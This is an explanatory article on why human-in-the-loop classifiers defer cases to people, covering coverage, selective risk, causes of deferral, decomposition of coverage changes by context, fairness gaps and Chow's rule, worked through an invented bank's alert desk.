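# Why human-in-the-loop classifiers defer: telling low confidence, novelty, instability and policy rules apart

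## How a classifier passes cases to people, and the four causes

A human-in-the-loop classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies some cases itself and leaves the rest to people. It suits work where most cases are easy and a wrong answer has serious consequences. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues found in their survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), that medicine is the most studied application. There, the software gives a diagnosis when its confidence is high enough, and a doctor takes the rest.

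Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Abstention is the model's part in the same event, which is to return no answer. Neither term implies that the model would have got the case wrong or that its confidence was low.

A hypothetical bank's alert desk handles 10,000 cases a month. Each case is an alert on a payment or an account, and the classifier has to label it suspicious or harmless.

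### One alert's path

In the invented example, an alert reaches the bank's desk as a row of features: the amount, the countries involved, the age of the account, and what the customer usually pays and to whom. The classifier gives each label a score, say 0.93 for harmless and 0.07 for suspicious, and the label with the higher score is its best answer. The alert then goes through a set of gates. A gate is a test that can send a case to a person, such as a minimum score, a check that the alert resembles the training data, or a written rule. If no gate fires, the bank acts on the best answer without human review. If any gate fires, the alert joins a queue and an analyst decides it.

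Some gates can run before the classifier produces a score. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separated rejector, which filters cases before the classifier runs and uses none of its output, and a dependent rejector, which works from that output. A resemblance check can run before the classifier, but a minimum-score gate has to run after it because it needs the score. The order affects record-keeping because an alert stopped by an earlier gate may never get a score, and then nobody can tell whether a low score would have stopped it too.

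The survey also covers integrated models, in which rejection is one of a single model's possible outputs. These models combine prediction and rejection, so an outside observer can't separate their effects. Staff who want to know why a case went to a person are much better off with separate gates that they can inspect one at a time.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate on the cases that the classifier decides itself. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write both with a selection function $g$, where $g(x)=1$ if the classifier's answer $f(x)$ stands and $g(x)=0$ if the model abstains:

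$$\phi(g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(g)}$$

Here $\phi$ is coverage, $R$ is selective risk, $X$ is a case drawn at random, $Y$ is its true label, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a finite batch, selective risk is the number of wrong automatic decisions divided by the total number of automatic decisions.

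Suppose ten alerts at the invented desk have best-answer scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.55, and the best answer is wrong for the alerts at 0.88, 0.66 and 0.55. With no gates, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 3/10, or 30%. A gate that defers alerts scoring below 0.80 leaves seven, one of which has a wrong best answer. Coverage is then 70%, and selective risk is 1/7, or about 14%, because the denominator excludes deferred alerts. Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves five alerts, all with correct best answers, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is zero.

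The improvement reduces coverage. At a threshold of 0.80, the gate defers the alert at 0.74, which the classifier would have got right, and at 0.90 it also defers the one at 0.83. With 10,000 cases a month, each percentage point of lost coverage sends another 100 alerts to the analysts. The overall coverage figure can also hide much lower coverage for some groups of customers.

Selective risk also excludes the analysts' decisions. If an analyst gets one of the three alerts below 0.80 wrong, the invented desk has made two mistakes in ten alerts, but selective risk is still one in seven.

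### The other meaning of "coverage"

Anyone who reads further in this literature will meet "coverage" with a different meaning. Conformal prediction is a method that outputs a set of labels for each case instead of a single label. The user picks an error allowance $\alpha$, and the method guarantees that the set $C(X)$ contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \geq 1-\alpha$$

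In conformal prediction, coverage is how often the set contains the true answer, not how many cases the classifier decides. The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information.

A classifier can have conformal coverage of 100% and, in the sense defined above, coverage of zero. With two labels, a prediction set can hold one label, both, or neither, and Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, accept only the sets with exactly one label as decisions. If a program returned both "suspicious" and "harmless" for every alert, every set would contain the true label, but none would count as a decision.

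Less extreme cases are easier to misread. Suppose a conformal method with $\alpha = 0.10$ handles 100 alerts, returns one label for 60 of them and both labels for the other 40, and leaves out the true label ten times. The 40 sets with both labels always include the true one, so all ten errors fall among the 60 single-label sets. Selective risk is then 10/60, or about 17%, even though the method has 90% coverage. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers used several different formulas for the error rate of single-label sets, none of them quite right.

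*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses "coverage" in a third way, with a "coverage constraint" that caps the share of cases that go to the human. From here on, coverage means the share that the classifier decides itself.

### Ambiguity and novelty

Researchers usually divide the reasons for rejecting a case into ambiguity and novelty. Hendrickx and colleagues describe an ambiguity rejection as one where the case lies in a region where the model can't recover the right relation between features and label. This region is usually near the decision boundary, where the best answer changes from one label to the other. In a novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data.

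Ambiguity can arise because the classes overlap. Two alerts may have identical features but different true labels because the fact that distinguishes them, such as an invoice or a phone call, isn't among the features. Ambiguity can also arise because the model is too simple, for instance when it uses a straight boundary for data that need a curved one. More training examples of the same sort won't fix either problem. Novelty arises because no training set covers every situation, sensors break, people craft inputs to mislead the model, and conditions change after the training data are collected.

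This division is not entirely sharp, because researchers define ambiguity differently. Ruggieri and Pugnana tie it to randomness that nobody can reduce, whereas Hendrickx and colleagues also include cases where the model is too simple, which a better model could resolve.

Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, points out that one can typically spot an outlier without any labels, by comparing the new input with the training inputs, while spotting an ambiguous case takes the labels and often the trained model as well. Many common classifiers learn only where the boundary between the classes runs, not where training data were plentiful or absent, so a high score from such a model is no evidence that the case resembles anything in its training data.

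### Why instability and policy rules need their own names

Instability means that the answer changes when someone retrains the model or slightly alters the input. Hendrickx and colleagues count disagreement among several models as a sign of ambiguity, but an experiment in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is a good reason to treat instability separately from ambiguity. They trained 100 logistic regression models, each on a different random subsample of COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, and compared the predictions for two people. All 100 models agreed about one person but split on the other, so picking one model to deploy would have amounted to picking the second person's prediction at random.

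Someone who deploys a single model sees one answer per person and can't see the split among the 100 models. Good calibration doesn't reveal it either. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about nine in ten of its answers at 0.9 are right. Calibration compares one model's scores with the true labels, but the split arises from the training process, which could have produced any of the 100.

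The remedies also differ. Training more models doesn't reduce the overlap between classes, but having many models vote does reduce instability. When Cooper and colleagues added a round of voting before their stability check, the check rejected fewer cases, though the error rate on the accepted cases rose somewhat.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) concerns a hate-speech pipeline that can allow a post, flag it or send it to human review. One version of the pipeline sends a post to review when the higher of its two class probabilities is below 0.965, a threshold the researchers tuned on clean English text. Another does so when altered versions of the post lead to different actions. The probability threshold uses only one version of the post, so it can't detect that disagreement directly.

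Instability and low confidence often occur together, because a small shift can move a case near the decision boundary across it. Instability still needs its own name because some cases have a high confidence score but would get a different answer if the classifier were retrained.

Unlike ambiguity and novelty, a policy rule that a person must decide gives no reason to expect a wrong answer. The rule applies whether the model's score is 0.51 or 0.99, and it would still apply to a perfect model.

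The closest parallel is a proposed design for AI assistants. *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (2026) proposes labeling every refusal with its type, because a single confidence score would lump the types together. One type is a request that a higher-priority policy forbids. That isn't quite the same as a case reserved for a person, but the argument still applies, and it seems stronger for a classifier. A policy case may get a high confidence score, and a log of scores would then not show why the case was deferred.

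### The four causes at the invented desk

That leaves four causes. The first is called low confidence because a gate can't test ambiguity directly, only the score. Suppose the invented bank's minimum score is 0.80.

1. Low-confidence deferral happens because the score of the best answer is below a threshold. A café owner pays in cash every evening, in amounts that fit ordinary takings and would equally fit someone splitting a large sum to avoid notice. The best answer, harmless, scores 0.58.
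2. Novelty deferral happens because the input is unlike the classifier's training data. An alert comes from an instant-payment service that the invented bank launched last month, after it had assembled the training set. The classifier still gives harmless a score of 0.96, and that number deserves little trust.
3. Instability deferral happens because the answer changes when someone retrains the model or slightly alters the input. An alert scores 0.86 for harmless. The invented bank then trains 20 versions of the model on resampled data, and 12 of them answer harmless while 8 answer suspicious.
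4. Policy deferral happens because a rule set by people requires it, whatever the model's score. The customer holds high public office, and the invented bank's own rules reserve all such alerts for an analyst. The score is 0.99.

All four alerts go to the same queue and look identical in a monthly count of deferrals, but the invented bank should respond to each one differently.

| Cause | A sensible response | Wasted effort |
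|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Add a feature that separates the classes, or accept that analysts will decide these alerts | Collecting more alerts with the same features |
| Novelty | Label alerts of the new kind and retrain | Moving the score threshold |
| Instability | Let several models vote, or enlarge a small training set | Swapping in another single model |
| Policy rule | Ask the rule's owner whether it still needs to cover these alerts | Any work on the model |

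The novelty row follows an example from Schuster. If a dog-breed classifier trained on summer photographs abstains on a dog in the snow, its builders should collect photographs from other seasons. Collecting more varied data would not help the café owner, whose alert is well within the range of familiar data.

Separating the causes matters in practice because a manager who knows only that deferrals rose last month can't tell which row of the table applies. More than one row can apply, since a single alert can trip several gates. Research offers limited help, as Ruggieri and Pugnana found rather little work on explaining why a model rejected a particular case.

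Learning to defer, by contrast, trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, at least in the version that Mozannar and colleagues study. The rule also takes into account how well the person, who may have information the model lacks, would do on the case. A deferral therefore depends on a comparison between the model and the person, and it may have no single stated cause.

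## Breaking coverage down by context

A context is an operating condition in which cases arise, such as a site, a shift, a device, a language or a type of customer. If every case belongs to exactly one context, overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each:

$$C=\sum_k w_k C_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of cases that arise in context $k$, and $C_k$ is the coverage within that context. Many sets of $C_k$ give the same $C$, so a steady $C$ is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

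The invented bank's 10,000 monthly alerts come from head office, the branches and a newly acquired subsidiary. This is how two consecutive months might look:

| Context | Alerts per month | Deferred, first month | Coverage | Deferred, next month | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 7,000 | 700 | 90% | 560 | 92% |
| Branches | 2,000 | 600 | 70% | 600 | 70% |
| Subsidiary | 1,000 | 700 | 30% | 840 | 16% |
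| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 80% |

The total in the bottom row is 2,000 deferrals both times, so a manager who watches only that row will miss the rise in the subsidiary's deferral rate from 70% to 84%. Head office produces seven times as many alerts as the subsidiary, so a two-point fall in its deferral rate is enough to offset the subsidiary's 14-point rise.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) summarizes uneven coverage with a coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the least-covered group. At the invented bank, the gap grows from 50 points to 64. The gap doesn't explain why the subsidiary's coverage is low. The cause could be anything from missing training data to a rule that reserves the subsidiary's alerts for analysts.

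### When the mix of cases changes

Overall coverage can also fall because the mix of alerts changes, even if the classifier behaves exactly as before. Suppose the deferral rates stay at 10% for head office, 30% for the branches and 70% for the subsidiary, but next month 6,000 alerts come from head office, 2,000 from the branches and 2,000 from the subsidiary. Deferrals are then 600, 600 and 1,400, or 2,600 in all, and coverage drops from 80% to 74%.

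Demographers have the same problem with death rates. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if people of any given age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting such a difference into two parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, set out its simplest form. Write $D$ for the overall deferral rate, $r_k$ for the deferral rate in context $k$, and a prime for next month's values:

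$$D'-D=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{r_k+r'_k}{2}\,(w'_k-w_k)}_{\text{mix effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_k+w'_k}{2}\,(r'_k-r_k)}_{\text{rate effect}}$$

The mix effect comes from changes in the share of cases that arise in each context, and the rate effect from changes in how often each context's cases go to a person. In the example with 2,600 deferrals, no rate changed, so the rate effect is zero and the mix effect accounts for the whole six-point rise. The context with a 10% deferral rate lost 10 percentage points of share, which lowered the overall rate by one point, and the context with a 70% rate gained 10, which raised it by seven.

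In the earlier example, where the subsidiary's rate rose to 84%, the shares didn't change, so the mix effect is zero. The total rate effect is also zero, because the effects of −1.4 points at head office and +1.4 points at the subsidiary cancel out. A monthly report should therefore show the rate effect for each context as well as the total.

If both changes happen in the same month, the invented bank defers 480, 600 and 1,680 alerts. The overall deferral rate rises by 7.6 points, from 20% to 27.6%, and the decomposition looks like this:

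| Context | Mix effect (points) | Rate effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Head office | 9% × −10 = −0.9 | 65% × −2 = −1.3 |
| Branches | 30% × 0 = 0 | 20% × 0 = 0 |
| Subsidiary | 77% × +10 = +7.7 | 15% × +14 = +2.1 |
| All | +6.8 | +0.8 |

Most of the rise comes from the subsidiary's growth. Individual entries in the mix column are easy to misread because any context that grows gets a positive entry, even if its deferral rate is so low that its growth pulls the total down. Only the sum of that column means much, but the entries in the rate column can be read individually.

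Kitagawa also had a version with a third part, an interaction between the two changes. With the first month's figures as weights, the hypothetical bank's 7.6 points split into a mix effect of 6.0, a rate effect of zero and an interaction of 1.6, mainly because the subsidiary grew and got worse at the same time. Using the average of the two months' figures as weights instead adds half of the 1.6 to each effect. Either version is defensible, but a team that switches between them will report changes in the effects that are due only to the switch.

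The two effects can also have opposite signs. Suppose the invented bank installs a better classifier that lowers the deferral rates to 9%, 28% and 65%, in the same month the mix shifts to 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000. Deferrals total 2,400, so overall coverage falls from 80% to 76% even though it rose in every context. The rate effect on deferrals is −1.8 points and the mix effect is +5.8. Without the decomposition, the bank would probably blame the new classifier for the drop in coverage.

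The method needs only rates and shares, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, so a team can apply it to published monthly totals without seeing any customer's record. It also answers a different question from a regression. The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives the example that race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, while changes in racial composition explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, belonging to the subsidiary can be the best predictor of deferral in both months and still explain none of the change between them.

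The split between mix and rate effects depends on which contexts the analyst chooses to count, so a rate effect can be a mix effect at a finer level. Suppose the classifier defers 90% of the subsidiary's business-account alerts and 50% of its personal-account alerts. When the two kinds are equally common, the subsidiary's deferral rate is 70%. If business accounts grow to 85% of its alerts, the rate rises to 84%, the same rise as in the first table, with no change in how the classifier treats either kind.

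### Choosing contexts before looking at the results

The choice of how to divide the alerts can be misused, mostly innocently. Someone who tries enough ways of dividing 10,000 alerts will find a slice with very low coverage, and can easily invent an explanation afterwards. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that design choices in a breakdown by group affect the results and therefore the conclusions, and they call for better documentation of those choices and the reasons for them.

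The safest contexts for analyzing deferral are those staff know when the case arrives, such as site, language and payment channel. "Difficult alerts" doesn't qualify, because defining difficulty by the classifier's score guarantees low coverage for those alerts. The field also has to exist for every case, including those the classifier decides itself, because coverage is calculated as a share of all cases. Cases with a blank field should be a separate context, since whatever caused the blank may also cause deferral.

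It is harder to decide how finely to divide the contexts. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier work on abstention for checking fairness only across coarse groups and not between smaller subgroups. It also argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. If that's right, coarse contexts hide the subgroups with the lowest coverage. But splitting three sites by six languages and four payment channels makes 72 contexts, many with only a handful of alerts.

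Sahoo and colleagues show one way to keep the results from influencing such choices. They fixed their scores, target coverages and minimum group size on validation images from one dataset, then ran a second dataset once without changing any settings. They also disclose that they had already run the first dataset's test images once while checking their software. The invented bank could write down its contexts and planned comparisons in one month and apply them to the next month's alerts. A surprising slice found by accident is still worth investigating, as long as somebody checks it on alerts that weren't used to find it.

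### Intervals and many comparisons

The subsidiary's 700 deferrals out of 1,000 are an exact count for that month. An interval matters when estimating the underlying rate, the one that would emerge over many months under the same conditions. The usual textbook choice, the Wald interval, is the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that it behaves erratically and that the common advice about when it is safe can't be trusted. It fails most visibly at the extremes. If a context has 20 alerts and the classifier defers all of them, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%.

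For small samples Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or another called the Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 20 deferrals out of 20 it runs from 83.9% to 100%, which is much more believable.

The subsidiary's rise from 700 deferrals out of 1,000 to 840 is very unlikely to be chance, since the interval is 67.1% to 72.8% for the first count and 81.6% to 86.1% for the second. In a context with 20 alerts, a rise from 14 deferrals to 17 starts from the same observed rate and is about as large in percentage points, but it could easily be chance because the interval for 14 out of 20 is 48.1% to 85.5%.

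These figures assume that the cases are independent. If one company raised 200 of the subsidiary's alerts, those alerts would tend to have the same outcome, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. Sahoo and colleagues had this problem in an experiment that placed each bird on four different backgrounds. Because pictures of the same bird aren't independent, they estimated the uncertainty by resampling birds and keeping each bird's four pictures together. The invented bank could resample customers in the same way.

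Estimating an error rate takes more cases than estimating a deferral rate, because selective risk counts only automatic decisions. A context with 100 alerts and an 84% deferral rate has only 16 automatic decisions for estimating the error rate. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only when the model has answered at least 25 of its images. The rule is sensible, but it means that the contexts with the most deferral are the most likely to have no reported error rate.

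Testing more contexts also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the invented bank tests 40 contexts for a change each month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. It should expect two false alarms a month, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each interval then has 99.875% confidence, and $z$ rises to about 3.23. For 700 out of 1,000, the interval widens only to between 65.1% and 74.5%. For 14 out of 20, it runs from about 35% to 91%, which is too wide to be much use. The correction has to count every comparison anyone made, including those left out of the report.

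### When deferral widens gaps in accuracy

Measuring accuracy by context, unlike measuring coverage, requires knowing the correct answers. It can show that deferring the least confident cases hasn't made the remaining automatic decisions more accurate for everyone, which is a worse problem than uneven deferral.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets: photographs of faces, photographs of birds, online comments, chest X-rays, and pairs of sentences. In each dataset, a misleading cue tends to accompany one of the labels. In the X-ray data, the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It can then miss fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need treatment. The researchers made a group from each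 combination of label and cue, trained standard models without giving them the group labels, and measured each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold.

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, going from full coverage to 50% average coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Selective risk fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next-worst.

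On CelebA, the face dataset, worst-group accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the other three datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. Earlier work had found models relying on misleading cues in all five datasets, so the experiments show what can happen when models do this but don't show how common it is.

The explanation lies in what Jones and colleagues call the margin distribution. Take the model's confidence in each answer and put a minus sign in front of it if the answer is wrong. Confident correct answers then lie far to the right of zero, confident mistakes far to the left, and uncertain answers of both kinds near the middle. A threshold $\tau$ removes everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(t)$ is the share of cases with a margin of at most $t$, accuracy on what remains is

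$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

A group's accuracy on the cases the classifier accepts is the number of correct answers above the confidence threshold divided by the number of all answers above it. Raising the threshold improves this accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the mistakes than of the correct answers. For example, if a group has three correct answers scoring 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85 and two wrong ones scoring 0.90 and 0.95, its accuracy is 60% without a threshold. A threshold of 0.80 leaves one correct answer and two mistakes, so accuracy falls to 33%.

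Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if it is at least 50% with no abstention, and falls if it starts lower. CelebA's worst group started below 50%. Average accuracy over all groups usually starts well above 50%, which is why abstention nearly always looks good in the overall figures.

### How much unevenness to expect

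Deferral is meant to catch errors, so a group with more errors should have more deferrals. Uneven coverage alone therefore doesn't prove that the classifier treats a group badly. Jones and colleagues built a comparison called the group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, it keeps as many correct answers and as many wrong answers as the real classifier, but picks them at random, regardless of group.

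For example, in a made-up test set of 400 cases, with 200 in each group, the classifier's threshold keeps 240 of its 320 correct answers and 40 of its 80 wrong ones. The reference therefore keeps 75% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones in each group.

| Group | No deferral | Classifier after deferral | Group-agnostic reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 right, 20 wrong (90%) | 155 right, 6 wrong (96%) | 135 right, 10 wrong (93%) |
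| B | 140 right, 60 wrong (70%) | 85 right, 34 wrong (71%) | 105 right, 30 wrong (78%) |

Deferral raised accuracy in group B by about one point, while an even-handed choice of the same number of cases would have raised it by eight. Coverage in the reference is 72.5% for group A and 67.5% for group B, so the difference in errors alone would produce a gap of five points. The classifier's actual coverage is 80.5% for group A and 59.5% for group B, a gap of 21 points.

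The reference can't run as a live system because it uses the true label of every case. It can be used to audit labeled cases if the log also includes shadow predictions, the answers the classifier would have given on the cases it deferred. Jones and colleagues found that real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst groups in their five datasets. They also proved that when two groups have margin distributions of the same shape (within a common family), but one is shifted toward more errors, the worse group does no better than the reference at any threshold.

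As a remedy, Jones and colleagues retrained the model before adding the threshold, using group DRO, which minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This made accuracy more similar across groups at full coverage, and abstention then helped the worst groups at a rate close to the reference. But group DRO needs group labels during training, which many organizations don't have. They left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

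### What later work confirmed and changed

Several later papers accept the finding and add to the concern. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that deferring uncertain cases to people is far from neutral, because uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

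Setting the same error limit for every group doesn't equalize deferral rates either. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method meant to keep each group's error rate within a common limit. The model has to abstain more often on groups where it makes more mistakes to stay within that limit, so the paper recommends monitoring how often each group gets an answer as well as how often the answer is wrong.

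Sahoo and colleagues ran a more direct retest on three vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They did not train the models further. One test set was Waterbirds, the bird dataset from the 2020 experiments, where the misleading cue is a land or water background. The other was NICO++, which has photographs of 60 categories of object in six contexts.

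The 2020 finding held up on Waterbirds, where the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six combinations of model and prompt style (28.1% against 22.7% in one of them). On NICO++, no model's worst context was clearly above the reference. The finding therefore looks real but dependent on the data, so a team would need to test its own cases to know whether it applies.

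The choice of score also mattered. Sahoo and colleagues compared two scores built from logits, the raw class scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities: the difference between the two highest logits, and the highest logit alone. On Waterbirds, at a target coverage of 80%, the difference score gave coverage gaps of 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 points for the three models under the main prompt style. Using the highest logit cut the gaps to 4.2, 4.0 and 6.2 points, but raised overall error among the answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did little for one model's coverage gap. Their intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, but the Waterbirds reduction was distinguishable from zero in all nine combinations of model and coverage level, so it probably isn't due to chance in a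 single test.

A smaller coverage gap can also be worthless, because adding random noise to a score shrinks the gap but lets more errors through. With enough noise, the classifier defers cases at random. Sahoo and colleagues therefore tested whether the highest logit beat a noisy version of the difference score. It did on Waterbirds. On NICO++ with OpenAI's CLIP model, however, some amount of noise made the difference score better than the highest logit on either the coverage gap or overall error, and at least as good on the other.

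They also relate the gap to a quantity that requires no true labels. Let $A_g$ be the probability that a random case from group $g$ has a higher score than a random case from outside it, with ties counting as half, and let $\pi_g$ be the group's share of cases. Averaged over overall coverage levels from 0 to 100%, the group's shortfall in coverage is $(1-\pi_g)(\tfrac12-A_g)$. If the invented bank's subsidiary produces 10% of alerts and one of its alerts outscores an outside alert 25% of the time, its average shortfall from a score threshold is 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5 percentage points. The shortfall at any one threshold can be larger or smaller, and these figures exclude deferrals by other gates.

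### Who is left among the decided cases

A 2026 preprint gives an unusually plain account of which cases a classifier passes over. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, built a detector that judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The detector, also called SIFT, abstained on 51% of the reasoning traces. Mohammad and colleagues compared those traces with the ones it decided:

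| | Abstained | Decided |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (pieces of words) | 412 | 287 |
| From tests in another language | 38.2% | 12.4% |
| From tests on another model | 41.7% | 15.1% |
| Final answer correct | 48.1% | 67.3% |

The percentages are shares of each column, so 38.2% is the share of abstentions that came from tests in another language, not the abstention rate on those tests. Out of every 1,000 traces, SIFT abstained on 510, about 195 of them from the language tests, and decided 490, about 61 of them from the language tests. It therefore abstained on about 76% of the language-test traces (195 of 256) and about 42% of the rest. The same calculation gives about 74% for the tests on another model. The overall coverage of 49% is a weighted average of about 24% on the language tests and 58% elsewhere.

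SIFT abstained more often on traces with wrong final answers, which suggests that it was picking out difficult cases, as it should. But Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that the traces it decided were easier than average, and that it was unfair to compare SIFT at 49% coverage with other detectors at full coverage. When they compared detectors at 70% coverage, SIFT scored 0.64 on their measure of consistency and a simpler method scored 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance.

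Comparisons between contexts need the same caution. At the invented bank, the classifier decides 6,300 of head office's 7,000 alerts but only 300 of the subsidiary's 1,000. If those 300 are the subsidiary's easiest alerts, the subsidiary's selective risk could match head office's even if the classifier would do far worse across all the subsidiary's alerts.

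## Measuring low confidence

How many cases a low-confidence gate defers depends on its threshold, how well the confidence scores match the classifier's actual accuracy, and how difficult the cases are.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to choose the threshold goes back to C.-K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 when a character-recognition machine should decline to read a character. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and passing a case to a person costs $d$. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the best answer for case $x$ is right, deciding the case automatically has an expected cost of $1-p(x)$. Choosing the cheaper option for every case gives the lowest total cost, so the classifier should defer when

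$$1-p(x) > d, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p(x) < 1-d$$

Only the best answer matters here because any other label is less likely to be right and so has a higher expected cost.

With $d=0.1$, the threshold is 0.9. If the classifier's best answer for an alert has a 95% chance of being right, deciding the alert has an expected loss of 0.05. This is less than the 0.10 for a referral, so the classifier decides it. At 82%, the expected loss is 0.18, so the alert goes to an analyst. Setting $d=0.1$ means accepting up to ten reviews to prevent one mistake. The invented bank's minimum score of 0.80 corresponds to $d=0.2$, or up to five reviews per mistake. The examples below use a threshold of 0.9.

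The referral cost, $d$, has to include analysts' mistakes as well as their time. If a wrong decision has a cost of 1, an analyst's time on an alert has a cost of 0.06, and analysts get 4% of deferred alerts wrong, then $d$ is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.

The rule changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that calling a suspicious alert harmless costs 1, calling a harmless alert suspicious costs 0.2, and a referral still costs $d = 0.1$. Let $q$ be the probability that the alert is suspicious. Answering "harmless" costs $q$ on average, which is less than a referral when $q$ is below 0.1. Answering "suspicious" costs $0.2(1-q)$ on average, which is less than a referral when $q$ is above 0.5. The invented bank would then need a confidence threshold of 0.9 for "harmless" and 0.5 for "suspicious".

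### Top probability, margin and entropy

Chow's rule uses the top probability, which is the probability of the most likely label. Two other common scores are the margin, which is the top probability minus the second-highest, and entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across labels.

With two labels the choice makes no difference to the ranking. The margin is $2p-1$ and entropy falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so all three scores put the cases in the same order. With more labels they can disagree. Suppose the invented bank splits "suspicious" into fraud and money laundering:

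| Alert | Harmless | Fraud | Laundering | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The order from most to least confident is C, A, B by top probability; C, B, A by margin; and A, C, B by entropy. A threshold of 0.9 on the top probability would defer all three regardless of order, but the order matters when analysts have time for only a fixed number of alerts and take the least confident first.

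When every mistake costs the same, top probability is the natural choice because it estimates the quantity in Chow's rule. The margin is better at showing that the top two labels have similar probabilities, as they do for alert A.

### Calibration changes the count

Chow's rule uses the probability that an answer is right, but a gate only has the model's score. The two match if the model is calibrated. Expected calibration error commonly measures the mismatch. It groups cases into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between accuracy and average score in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. Suppose one bin has 600 alerts with an average score of 0.95, and the model is right on 90% of them. Another has 400 alerts with an average score of 0.75, and the model is right on 70% of them. The expected calibration error is 0.05.

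Temperature scaling is the most widely used repair. It divides each logit $z_j$ (the raw class score) by a number $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two labels, the score depends only on the difference between the logits. If the difference is 3.0, the score is 0.95. With $T=2$ it falls to 0.82, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 now defers an alert that it used to let through, even though the alert's features and top-scoring label haven't changed.

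The effect on the monthly count can be large. With $T=2$, an alert needs an old score of about 0.988 to reach a new score of 0.9, so every alert that used to score between 0.90 and 0.988 now goes to an analyst. If 1,500 of the invented bank's 10,000 alerts are in that range, low-confidence deferrals rise by 1,500. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would restore exactly the old set of deferrals.

The recalibration may still be justified. If the classifier was right on only 82% of the alerts it used to score at 0.95, then under Chow's rule analysts should have been reviewing those alerts all along, and the old count was too low. But the rise in the count isn't evidence that this month's alerts are harder. The bank in this example should record $T$, the threshold and the model version with each count, and rescore last month's alerts with the new settings before comparing the two months.

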